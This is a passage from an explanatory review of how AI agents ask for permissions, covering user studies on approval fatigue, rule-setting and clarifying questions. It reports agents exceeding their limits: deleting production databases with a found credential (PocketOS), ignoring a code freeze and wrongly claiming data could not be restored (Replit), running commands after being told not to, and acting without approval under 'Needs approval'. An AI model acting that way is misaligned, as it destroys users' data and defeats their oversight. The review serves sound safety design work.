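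The experiment provides little evidence about needless refusals. A reviewer that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode stopped harmless commands in these sessions. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas an overly broad permission may allow an ordinary command on the wrong object.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The drop suggests fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before seeing it. Fatigue also can't explain why about five in six testers approved a dangerous command after relatively few prompts.

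The setting could have biased the results in either direction. People may take more care than usual when they know they are being evaluated, or less care in a test environment because they have nothing of their own to lose.

### Approval rates and real sessions

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The blog gu-log (2026) reported the company's figure as 93% in March. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. If 3% of prompts should be refused, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%. The rise from 93% to 97% could reflect different users or commands rather than less care.

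Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in. A model rated how much harm each session caused and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Rates in ordinary sessions would presumably be much lower. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

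Many users had reduced prompts by writing broad rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Frequent narrow prompts can therefore lead users to grant very broad permissions, even if each prompt was reasonable.

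### A choice between readings is a different task

The experiment didn't test answers to clarifying questions, so the 13.6% shouldn't be read as the share of people who would answer one carefully. If it were, and the other 86% all chose the broadest reading, then under the earlier decision rule the agent shouldn't ask even before the overnight job. A user who has approved 50 safe commands has learned that "allow" is nearly always right and gets her back to work. She has no such habitual answer to "Only your own merged branches, or everyone's?", and she reads that question while she is still thinking about what she wants.

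The closest evidence in the production data is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan resembles a stated default in that the user sees the agent's interpretation and can correct it before work begins. The higher rejection rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are better at finding excessive permissions in plans. A user may reject a plan because she prefers another design for the code, and a plan contains many decisions she could object to.

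Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, provide more direct evidence on planning. In their study, 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how users delegated work and how closely they stayed involved. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not improve people's ability to stop such actions, once visible, by as much. Interviews suggested that people stepped in when they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, and that having the controls to step in wasn't enough.

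This supports setting limits before the agent starts, since the benefit came mainly from having fewer bad actions to catch. But a plan only describes what the agent intends to do, so a user could approve a sensible plan alongside a permission policy that allows much more.

### Rules that put off the decision

People can also decide early by writing standing rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared such rules with permission prompts in a preregistered study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the stated tasks and seven went beyond them, including reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

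One group approved or denied each action. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Everyone saw the actions described in plain language.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
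|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about such an action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The group with rules blocked the least. After adjustment, its rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with model review. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the original random sample gave a similar result.

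The main reason was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This option leaves the decision for later, though it seems like a cautious middle choice. The "ask" rules triggered permission prompts for 199 of the 245 actions that went beyond the task, and participants approved 133 of them. Only 15 of the 245 actions ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Part of the problem may have been that each rule covered a whole category of actions. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked an airport ride that the task required, while an "allow" rule would also have permitted a $25 lounge pass. Before setting rules, participants had judged two example actions in each category. In 66 of the 140 cases, they answered the two examples differently, and 53 of those cases became "ask" rules. In another 52 cases, they answered "ask" to both examples, and nearly all of those became "ask"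 rules. So a little under half of the "ask" rules came from people who wanted different actions treated differently, and about as many came from people who wanted to be consulted each time.

Private information is a clearer case because every action in that category went beyond the task. Answering "never" would not have blocked anything the task needed, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and 10 chose "never". When they answered, they couldn't know which actions would come up that day.

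For the payments request, a question such as "May the agent delete branches: always, ask me or never?" would probably get the answer "ask me". That answer could produce 35 prompts, which would take over four and a half minutes at about 8 seconds each, the average in the group that approved everything. It is better for a compile step to ask whose branches the user means, because either answer settles the rule.

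Approving an action that Yan counts as overreach isn't necessarily an over-grant, because the assigned task may not have called for the action but the participant may have been happy to allow it. In the group with rules, for example, all 31 people whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call. The 66.8% approval rate also covers only people whose rule was "ask", so it leaves out those who refused outright with "never". The share of actions blocked avoids this second problem because it covers everyone in the group.

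The group that decided on every action denied about 60% of those beyond the task while completing 94% of the required ones. They did far better than the testers in the other study, who let through 86% of dangerous commands. Plain descriptions, fewer prompts (18 instead of dozens) and a larger share of prompts that deserved a refusal (more than a third, compared with one prompt per session in the other study) may each explain some of the difference. Nobody has varied these features one at a time.

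Plain wording also has a technical drawback, because software has to work out which tools count as "deleting" or "spending". Yan built a model-based classifier for this and tested it separately from the user study. When a simulated user set a "never" rule, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered.

In model review, the model referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them and blocked the other 54%. The model may do worse on unclear requests. Yan cites a separate stress test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

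### Answering questions can reduce checking

The best direct evidence on clarifying questions comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which 180 people used an AI assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or arranging a group dinner. Half got an answer immediately, and the other half first answered two questions, each with two options that spelled out a benefit and a drawback.

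Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. In the smart-lock scenario, for example, someone had to install the lock within a week, but the participant could choose whether to do it herself. Every participant completed three scenarios. One answer met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the answer with the written instructions, but this was hard. In a pilot with 21 people, only six spotted a broken requirement.

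People who answered the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answer, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more answers unchanged, including wrong ones. Their general trust in the assistant did not change, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected these changes.

Participants were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered than in the part without a question. Suppose a participant says she wants someone else to install the lock, and the answer recommends an installer who isn't free until the following month, after the deadline. She may think this part of the answer is right because it reflects her choice.

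A compile step could cause the same problem. Suppose the user asks the agent to delete "old merged branches", the system asks whose, and she answers "only mine". A faulty policy might limit deletion to her branches but drop the word "merged". She would see that the system had followed her answer and could miss that the policy no longer required the branches to be merged. Ordinary software can reduce this risk by checking, after she answers, that the policy still has a condition for every explicit limit in her request.

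Zheng and colleagues tested the questions together with an answer tailored to the replies. Some participants may have checked less because the answer suited them better, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of being asked questions. The decisions were also hypothetical, and none involved permissions. Still, the results are a reason not to judge clarifying questions by user satisfaction.

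Zheng and colleagues review earlier work that found that good questions helped people search for information and poor ones hindered them. They also cite a study that found that clarifying questions could raise trust and confidence but also demand more mental effort.

### Showing people what a vague rule would do

Monteiro and Das (2026) tested a much longer exchange in *Sketch-Based Access Control*. Their system, SBAC, helps people write rules for smart devices, such as who may use a camera and when. The user draws people, devices and permissions on a canvas. A model turns the drawing into rules with four fields (who, what, action and when), then displays cards listing ambiguities, conflicts and risks. The user can reply in conversation, edit a rule or change the drawing.

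The last stage tests the rules on concrete cases. A model divides each rule into factors, such as the person and the time, and generates values just inside and just outside the limit. Ordinary software selects a varied set of these cases, and the model writes them as short scenarios. A scenario might describe a guest trying to view the front camera at 11 p.m. and state whether the current rules would allow it. The user can confirm the result, change the rule or accept the risk.

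In a test of an early version, 14 participants in a simulated smart office often struggled to think of situations their rules should cover, and prompt cards with examples helped them write more complete rules. Monteiro and Das then tested the full system with 14 other people, who each brought a situation from their own lives.

Eleven of the 14 participants drew rules that went beyond the preferences they had written beforehand. Ten split a broad action into smaller ones, such as replacing "access" with either starting and stopping a device or controlling it fully. One narrowed "friends" to a list of approved friends after seeing a scenario about a friend of a friend. Five changed nothing in response to the test scenarios because their rules already did what they intended.

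Participants rated the match between their final rules and their intent 4.85 out of 5, and the system's usability 70.7 out of 100 on a standard scale. The average score on NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire where lower means less effort, was 20.8. Sessions took about an hour, but that included the questionnaires and an interview, so it doesn't show how long the rules alone would take.

The results are encouraging, but the study was small and had no comparison group. Participants judged their own rules, and nobody checked whether those rules would have allowed something they later regretted. They may also have been inclined to approve of rules they had just spent most of an hour on.

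Some SBAC participants formed their preferences while answering, which is a problem for the decision theory covered earlier because it assumes that the user's intent is fixed. One participant had not realised that administrative access should be limited to IT staff until the system asked about "access". Such a question is worth more than the standard calculation suggests, because without it the user would have had no reliable intent to act on. Changing preferences also make errors harder to measure, since a policy can match what the user wanted before the question but not what they want afterwards.

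Spending an hour on permissions is reasonable for a front door that many people will use for years, but not for deleting some branches. The compile step could adopt just the test cases. Two cases would distinguish the three payments policies: a colleague's merged branch, and an unmerged branch that nobody has touched for four months. Answering yes or no to each is easier than judging a written rule, and software can choose the cases by comparing the policies.

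### Predicting the answer instead of asking

A system can also spare the user a question by predicting her answer from her earlier answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and excluded two who gave invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant, and each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for travel, finance, health and other purposes. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

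For each item, participants could always share it, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it. On average, 33.8% of the answers were "always" and 10.7% were "never". In more than half of the answers, therefore, participants chose to be asked next time. "Ask" was also the most common choice among the standing rules.

Wu and colleagues then built a system that predicts a person's decisions from her past answers and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the person, and answers to one to four earlier requests raised it by 10.8%.

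A stricter confidence threshold raised accuracy to 94.4%, but the system made fewer predictions. According to the paper's introduction, this setting required a "compromise on making predictions for 74.1% of the data". The phrase could mean either that the system predicted 74.1% of the decisions or that it made no prediction for 74.1% of them. The overall accuracy is arithmetically possible under both readings.

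| Per 100 decisions | Made automatically | Of those, wrong | Returned to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prediction used | 100 | 15 | 0 |
| Strict threshold, if it covers 74.1% | 74 | 4 | 26 |
| Strict threshold, if it leaves out 74.1% | 26 | 1 or 2 | 74 |

A product team would need to establish whether 26 or 74 questions are left before relying on the 94.4%, because the system would remove most of the burden with 26 left, but users would still face most of the prompts with 74.

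A system that perfectly predicts what someone would click may still not set good permissions. Wu and colleagues found that no participant shared exactly the necessary data every time, and 97.0% shared unnecessary data at least once. Participants also said which data they thought each task required. They withheld unnecessary items 62.5% of the time when they recognised them as unnecessary, but shared them about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task required them. A system trained on these answers would learn people's mistakes about what tasks require as well as their preferences.

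Some participants may not have minded sharing more than the task needed, but the gap between 62.5% and about 22% withheld suggests that many did mind once they understood. An agent asking for a permission should therefore explain what the permission is for. In the payments case, telling the user "The task can be done without deleting unmerged branches" might help more than warning again that deletion is permanent.

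The predictions concern personal data, where people's choices were fairly consistent within a domain. But whether someone wants her colleagues' branches deleted may depend more on this week's work schedule than on her past answers, so a system that relies on her earlier cleanups could predict wrongly.

### When to interrupt

If some decisions have to wait until the work is under way, the system has to choose when to raise them. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result was wrong, people usually read back through the steps to find the error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One said that doing the task themselves would be easier if every step needed checking.

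Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to build a model that places checks where they minimise the expected total time. The model balances the time taken by frequent checks against the extra work to redo when checks come late. They tested it with 48 people, who each supervised agents both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them.

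The calculation counts only the time lost to an error. A permission system would also have to count the harm from irreversible actions, which would move the check to before the first deletion. The study didn't compare checks during the work with a question asked before the agent started.

### Open questions, fixed choices and stated defaults

An agent could ask an open question about which branches it may delete, offer a choice of interpretations, or state a default that the user can change. None of these studies compares the three formats on the same requests, and they measure time and error differently.

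| What people did | Study | Time or effort | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or rejected one technical command | Anthropic | not reported | approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands |
| Approved or rejected actions described plainly | Yan | 142 s for 18 decisions | approved 40.3% of actions beyond the task |
| Set rules, then answered any prompts | Yan | 129 s in total | let through 60.4% of actions beyond the task |
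| Chose between two options, twice | Zheng and colleagues | less time reviewing the result | accepted more wrong answers |
| Drew rules and discussed them | Monteiro and Das | session of about an hour | only self-rated |

Open questions let people express limits the system hadn't accounted for, but the smart-office participants often couldn't name such limits without examples. Fixed choices supply those examples and are quicker to answer. However, the options may not include what the user meant, and a user who has picked one may then check the result less. A stated default takes the least effort when it is right. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users will correct a wrong default, although they may just as easily accept one that is slightly too broad.

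Ratings of the questions aren't enough to make the choice. In one part of *Curiosity by Design* (2025), computing students compared clarifying questions from two models on five-point scales. The students weren't trying to get their own work done, so their ratings don't measure how long an answer takes or whether it leads to the right result.

Abandonment is the least understood of the three measures. Yan reports 121 complete submissions, and Zheng and colleagues report 188 people who finished, but these counts leave out anyone who gave up, and paid participants have a reason to continue. The nearest measure in real use is how often people turn questions off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That figure concerns repeated prompts, but a single question at the start of a task might be far less annoying.

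A fair test would give everyone the same request and the same three possible policies, and randomly assign each person one of the formats. Some people would see the question at the start of a session and others after 50 permission prompts, to separate the effect of format from that of fatigue. In some trials, the stated default or the compiled result should be wrong, to test whether people notice. Afterwards, each participant would mark which of the 35 branches the agent could delete. Researchers could then count the branches that the policy wrongly allowed or wrongly forbade, and record how long people took and how many left without answering. Another group should mark the branches before seeing any question, because the question may change what people want.

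## Records from agents in use

In experiments with volunteers, researchers can plant a danger and count how many people miss it. Records from agents in use lack that control, but they involve real data and users with something to lose. In two of the best-documented cases, agents deleted databases belonging to a customer of the app-building service Replit (July 2025) and a company called PocketOS (April 2026).

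### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its database to 24 April 2026. The two detailed accounts come from interested parties. Crane, the company's founder, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab wrote *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the blog of Railway, which hosted the database.

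Crane doesn't quote the original request, but he describes a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the agent's later explanation, one of its standing rules barred "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them.

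The agent could reach far more than staging. In a file unrelated to the task, it found a token, a stored key to PocketOS's Railway account. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete stored data. He writes that Railway doesn't let anyone limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab partly contradicts him, pointing out that Railway offers tokens that work only in one project or environment. But he concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required.

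When the agent ran into a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume with one call to Railway's API. The volume held the live production database that customers relied on. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. More than 30 hours later, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old copy. Railway has since recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab.

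When Crane asked the agent for its reasons, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model writes such explanations after the event, and they may not describe what led to the action. The command and the token's reach are better supported, since Railway confirms both.

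A question before the task would probably not have revealed the problem. According to Crane, the request had nothing to do with deleting data, and the need for a decision arose only when the credentials didn't match. A question at that point could have prevented the loss, depending on its wording. "May I delete the staging volume to fix the credentials?" would have repeated the agent's mistake of taking the volume for a staging one, and a user who made the same mistake might have said yes. Before asking, software would have had to look up which environments used the volume.

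A compiled policy could have blocked the call without a clarifying question. If the task needed access only to staging, even a rough compile step could have denied changes to production. The checks would have needed to cover shell commands and network traffic as well as the agent's official tools, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway with a key it had found on disk.

Compiling the standing rule word for word would not have stopped the deletion, because the rule literally covers only git, the program that tracks versions of code, and the deletion was a web request. The user presumably wanted protection from all irreversible actions, so the scope of the rule itself was unclear.

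Railway's own protection had a similar gap. Its dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now added the delay to that interface. This reduces the harm from granting an agent too many permissions, but doesn't make such grants less likely.

### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent when it deleted his live database. SaaStr has published an account, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) draws on his posts from the time.

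The Register reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, and Fortune (2025) reports that a "code and action freeze" was in force. Lemkin also says he gave eleven warnings in capital letters. None of these accounts quotes the original instruction, and they differ on what the warnings concerned. SaaStr connects them with unauthorized code changes, while The Register quotes Lemkin about them just after describing a database of invented people. Still, a user who has frozen all changes has clearly not agreed to have live data deleted.

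The agent had direct access to that data because the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which SaaStr admits it had never imagined. By its account, some database queries came back empty, and the agent then ran destructive commands that removed 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but the rollback worked.

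Nothing in the software enforced the freeze, so clearer wording would not have saved the database. If the agent had asked whether the freeze covered the database, it could still have ignored Lemkin's answer. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, after the deletion. He posted that nobody could enforce a freeze in such products, and he says the agent broke the new one seconds later. Crane describes a similar case from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands.

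A question about access might have helped. Before the first session, Replit could have told Lemkin that both versions of the app used the same database and asked whether the agent should be able to change it. He would at least have learned that his customers' records were exposed.

Replit's later design makes that question unnecessary. Within 72 hours, its chief executive announced separate databases for development and live use. According to Replit's documentation, agent sessions now connect to the development database and read live data through a read-only copy. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, in which a user can discuss changes without the agent making any, but SaaStr doubts that this mode enforces a freeze.

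In both incidents the user was wrong about what the agent could reach. Crane didn't know what his token allowed, and Lemkin didn't know which database his agent was using. A detector that reads only the request would miss both mistakes, but a program that checks before the task starts and lists what the agent's credentials can do might catch them.

### No rate from incidents

Both cases became public because they did damage. If the PocketOS agent had stopped at the credential mismatch and waited for an answer, Crane might have lost an afternoon and would have had no reason to write about it. Cases where an agent gets too little access seldom make news, so a developer who set loss values from published incidents would see almost no needless refusals among the many examples of excess access.

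Incidents also don't show how often agents work under the same conditions without causing harm. Other Railway customers presumably keep account-wide tokens on their machines, and other agents presumably run into mismatched credentials without deleting anything. The two cases therefore can't be used to estimate the probability of an unrequested deletion. They do establish that one can happen and roughly how much damage it does, which helps in setting the loss from an over-grant.

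Usage logs could supply some of the missing counts, such as how often agents stop to ask a clarifying question and on which tasks. Someone would still have to judge whether each question addressed the right gap in the request and came before the action.

### Frequent prompts or automatic review

Commercial agents rarely turn a request into permissions. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner compare 21 systems from the research literature with five products: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's ChatGPT chat mode, ChatGPT agent mode and Codex. They tested the products in May and June 2026 using new accounts. Where a product allowed it, they granted the agent a few permissions. They gave each agent tasks under every available setting, then revoked the permissions and tried again.

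Of the 21 proposed systems, twelve save the user effort, eleven define their rules with formal methods, and twelve enforce the rules without relying on a model's judgement. None does all three. Five predict a policy from the request or its context instead of asking the user for rules. Michael and Roesner label six systems as clearly letting users change or revoke a permission later, and none of these five is among them. If one of these five misreads "old branches", the user may have no direct way to correct the policy.

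The products mostly ask for permission during a task instead of settling it beforehand. Four of the five offer fixed choices such as "always allow" or "needs approval", and all four stop at least some of the time to ask about individual actions. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. When products don't ask, they tend to let a model decide and give the user little say over the decision.

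The Claude chatbot did this even when the user had chosen to be asked. With email drafts set to "Needs approval", it created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. When they asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. That explanation needs the same caution as the PocketOS agent's. If it is right, this was silent resolution, because Claude inferred a permission from the request without telling the user.

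The inference may well have been correct, since their test tasks included drafting an email. But a user who selects "Needs approval" has asked to make that decision herself, and the only stricter setting blocks the tool completely.

| Product | When it asked the user | What the user could not control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | by default, under "Needs approval" | automatic approval under that same setting |
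| Claude Cowork | before gaining access, such as to delete files in a folder | revoking that access within the app |
| ChatGPT chat mode | for every action with a permission setting | approving actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | no permission settings found | access inside its remote browser, including to Gmail |
| Codex | by default | automatic review for some tools but not others |

Codex was the most transparent about automatic review, which is off until the user turns it on. These observations cover five products from two companies over a few weeks, and the products change quickly. The observations describe settings and behaviour, so they can't show which design leads to fewer harmful actions or fewer blocked tasks.

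Some products reduce prompts in a third way, by running the agent in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. The agent asks only when it needs to cross the boundary. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). The benefit depends on where the boundary lies. A sandbox that included Lemkin's shared database would have let the agent delete it without a prompt.

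### What 21 products ship

Wang and colleagues examined 59 papers, 26 security add-ons and 21 agent products as of April 2026, and sorted the security mechanisms by what the user has to do. The 21 products are a different set from Michael and Roesner's 21 research systems.

| User's part | Products that use it | Papers that propose it |
|---|---|---|
| Set boundaries, such as folders or networks | 16 | 4 |
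| Approve actions during the work | 15 | 5 |
| Write rules | 14 | 13 |
| Label data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 8 |
| Only state the task, which software then checks actions against | 0 | 5 |

In four of the papers, a model writes the policy, but Wang and colleagues found no product that works this way. Users who write their own rules mostly write them in plain language, in files that the agent reads and is supposed to obey. Both database owners relied on such instructions. Usually a developer or administrator has to write the rules that separate software enforces.

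Permissions in these products also tend to grow, because each "always allow" widens what the agent may do and few products help the user narrow it again. Wang and colleagues call this scope creep and present the Replit deletion as an example, but SaaStr's account doesn't support that. The agent had access to live data because of how Replit had set up its databases, and nobody describes a series of approvals that widened its access. The case better fits something else Wang and colleagues describe, a default configuration that was too broad.

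The similarity among products does not establish that human participation is more reliable than automated checks, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a natural experiment and believe it does. A company may use approval prompts because they are simple to build or because they leave responsibility with the user, and the survey doesn't measure how often any mechanism prevented harm. Wang and colleagues also say that frequent approvals turn users into "OK-button machines", which fits the high approval rates in Anthropic's data.

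The zeros in the table may also be undercounts, because Wang and colleagues relied on public documentation and acknowledge that products may contain undisclosed mechanisms. Documentation can omit behaviour such as the approvals that Michael and Roesner found in Claude's browser log.

### Moving questions to the start

To reduce interruptions, Wang and colleagues propose software that would check a task description for ambiguities and for places where the agent might receive too much authority. It would ask the user about these during planning, before the agent starts, when she is already thinking about the task. A prompt during the work would pull her away from something else. They haven't built or tested such a system.

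The paper's own argument limits what early questions could achieve. It says that a user can't specify every permission in advance, because new subtasks appear, outside conditions change and the agent has to revise its plan. It concludes that no fixed authorization at the start can be a complete solution. This is compatible with asking early questions if they cover only what someone can know early, but the paper doesn't estimate how much that is.

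The share is large in the payments request because the system can ask about both the branches and the repository before the compile step finishes. In the PocketOS case, it was probably close to zero if the software read only the task description, since the credential mismatch came later.

The second half of the proposal, the search for excess authority, looks more useful for both incidents if software applies it to the agent's access as well as to the request. The software could report that a key on the user's machine can delete any volume in her account, or that the test app writes to the live database, and ask whether the agent should have that access. This extends what Wang and colleagues describe. It would work only if the hosting service lets software read a token's permissions, and even Railway's customer couldn't see them clearly.

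The remaining gaps need a policy that either denies whatever it doesn't cover and leaves the decision to the user, or keeps a permission undecided until the agent has learned more. Either way, some interruptions will again happen during the task. Michael and Roesner agree with Wang and colleagues that users need more control, but they want stronger enforcement that depends less on users' answers. The Replit case supports stronger enforcement because the user had already said no.

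A permission that the user adds during the work should also expire when the task ends. Otherwise, a system could ask careful questions at the start and still accumulate permissions, as Wang and colleagues describe. If the PocketOS agent had needed temporary access to a second volume, a grant that covered only that volume and expired that afternoon would have left nothing on disk for the next agent to find.
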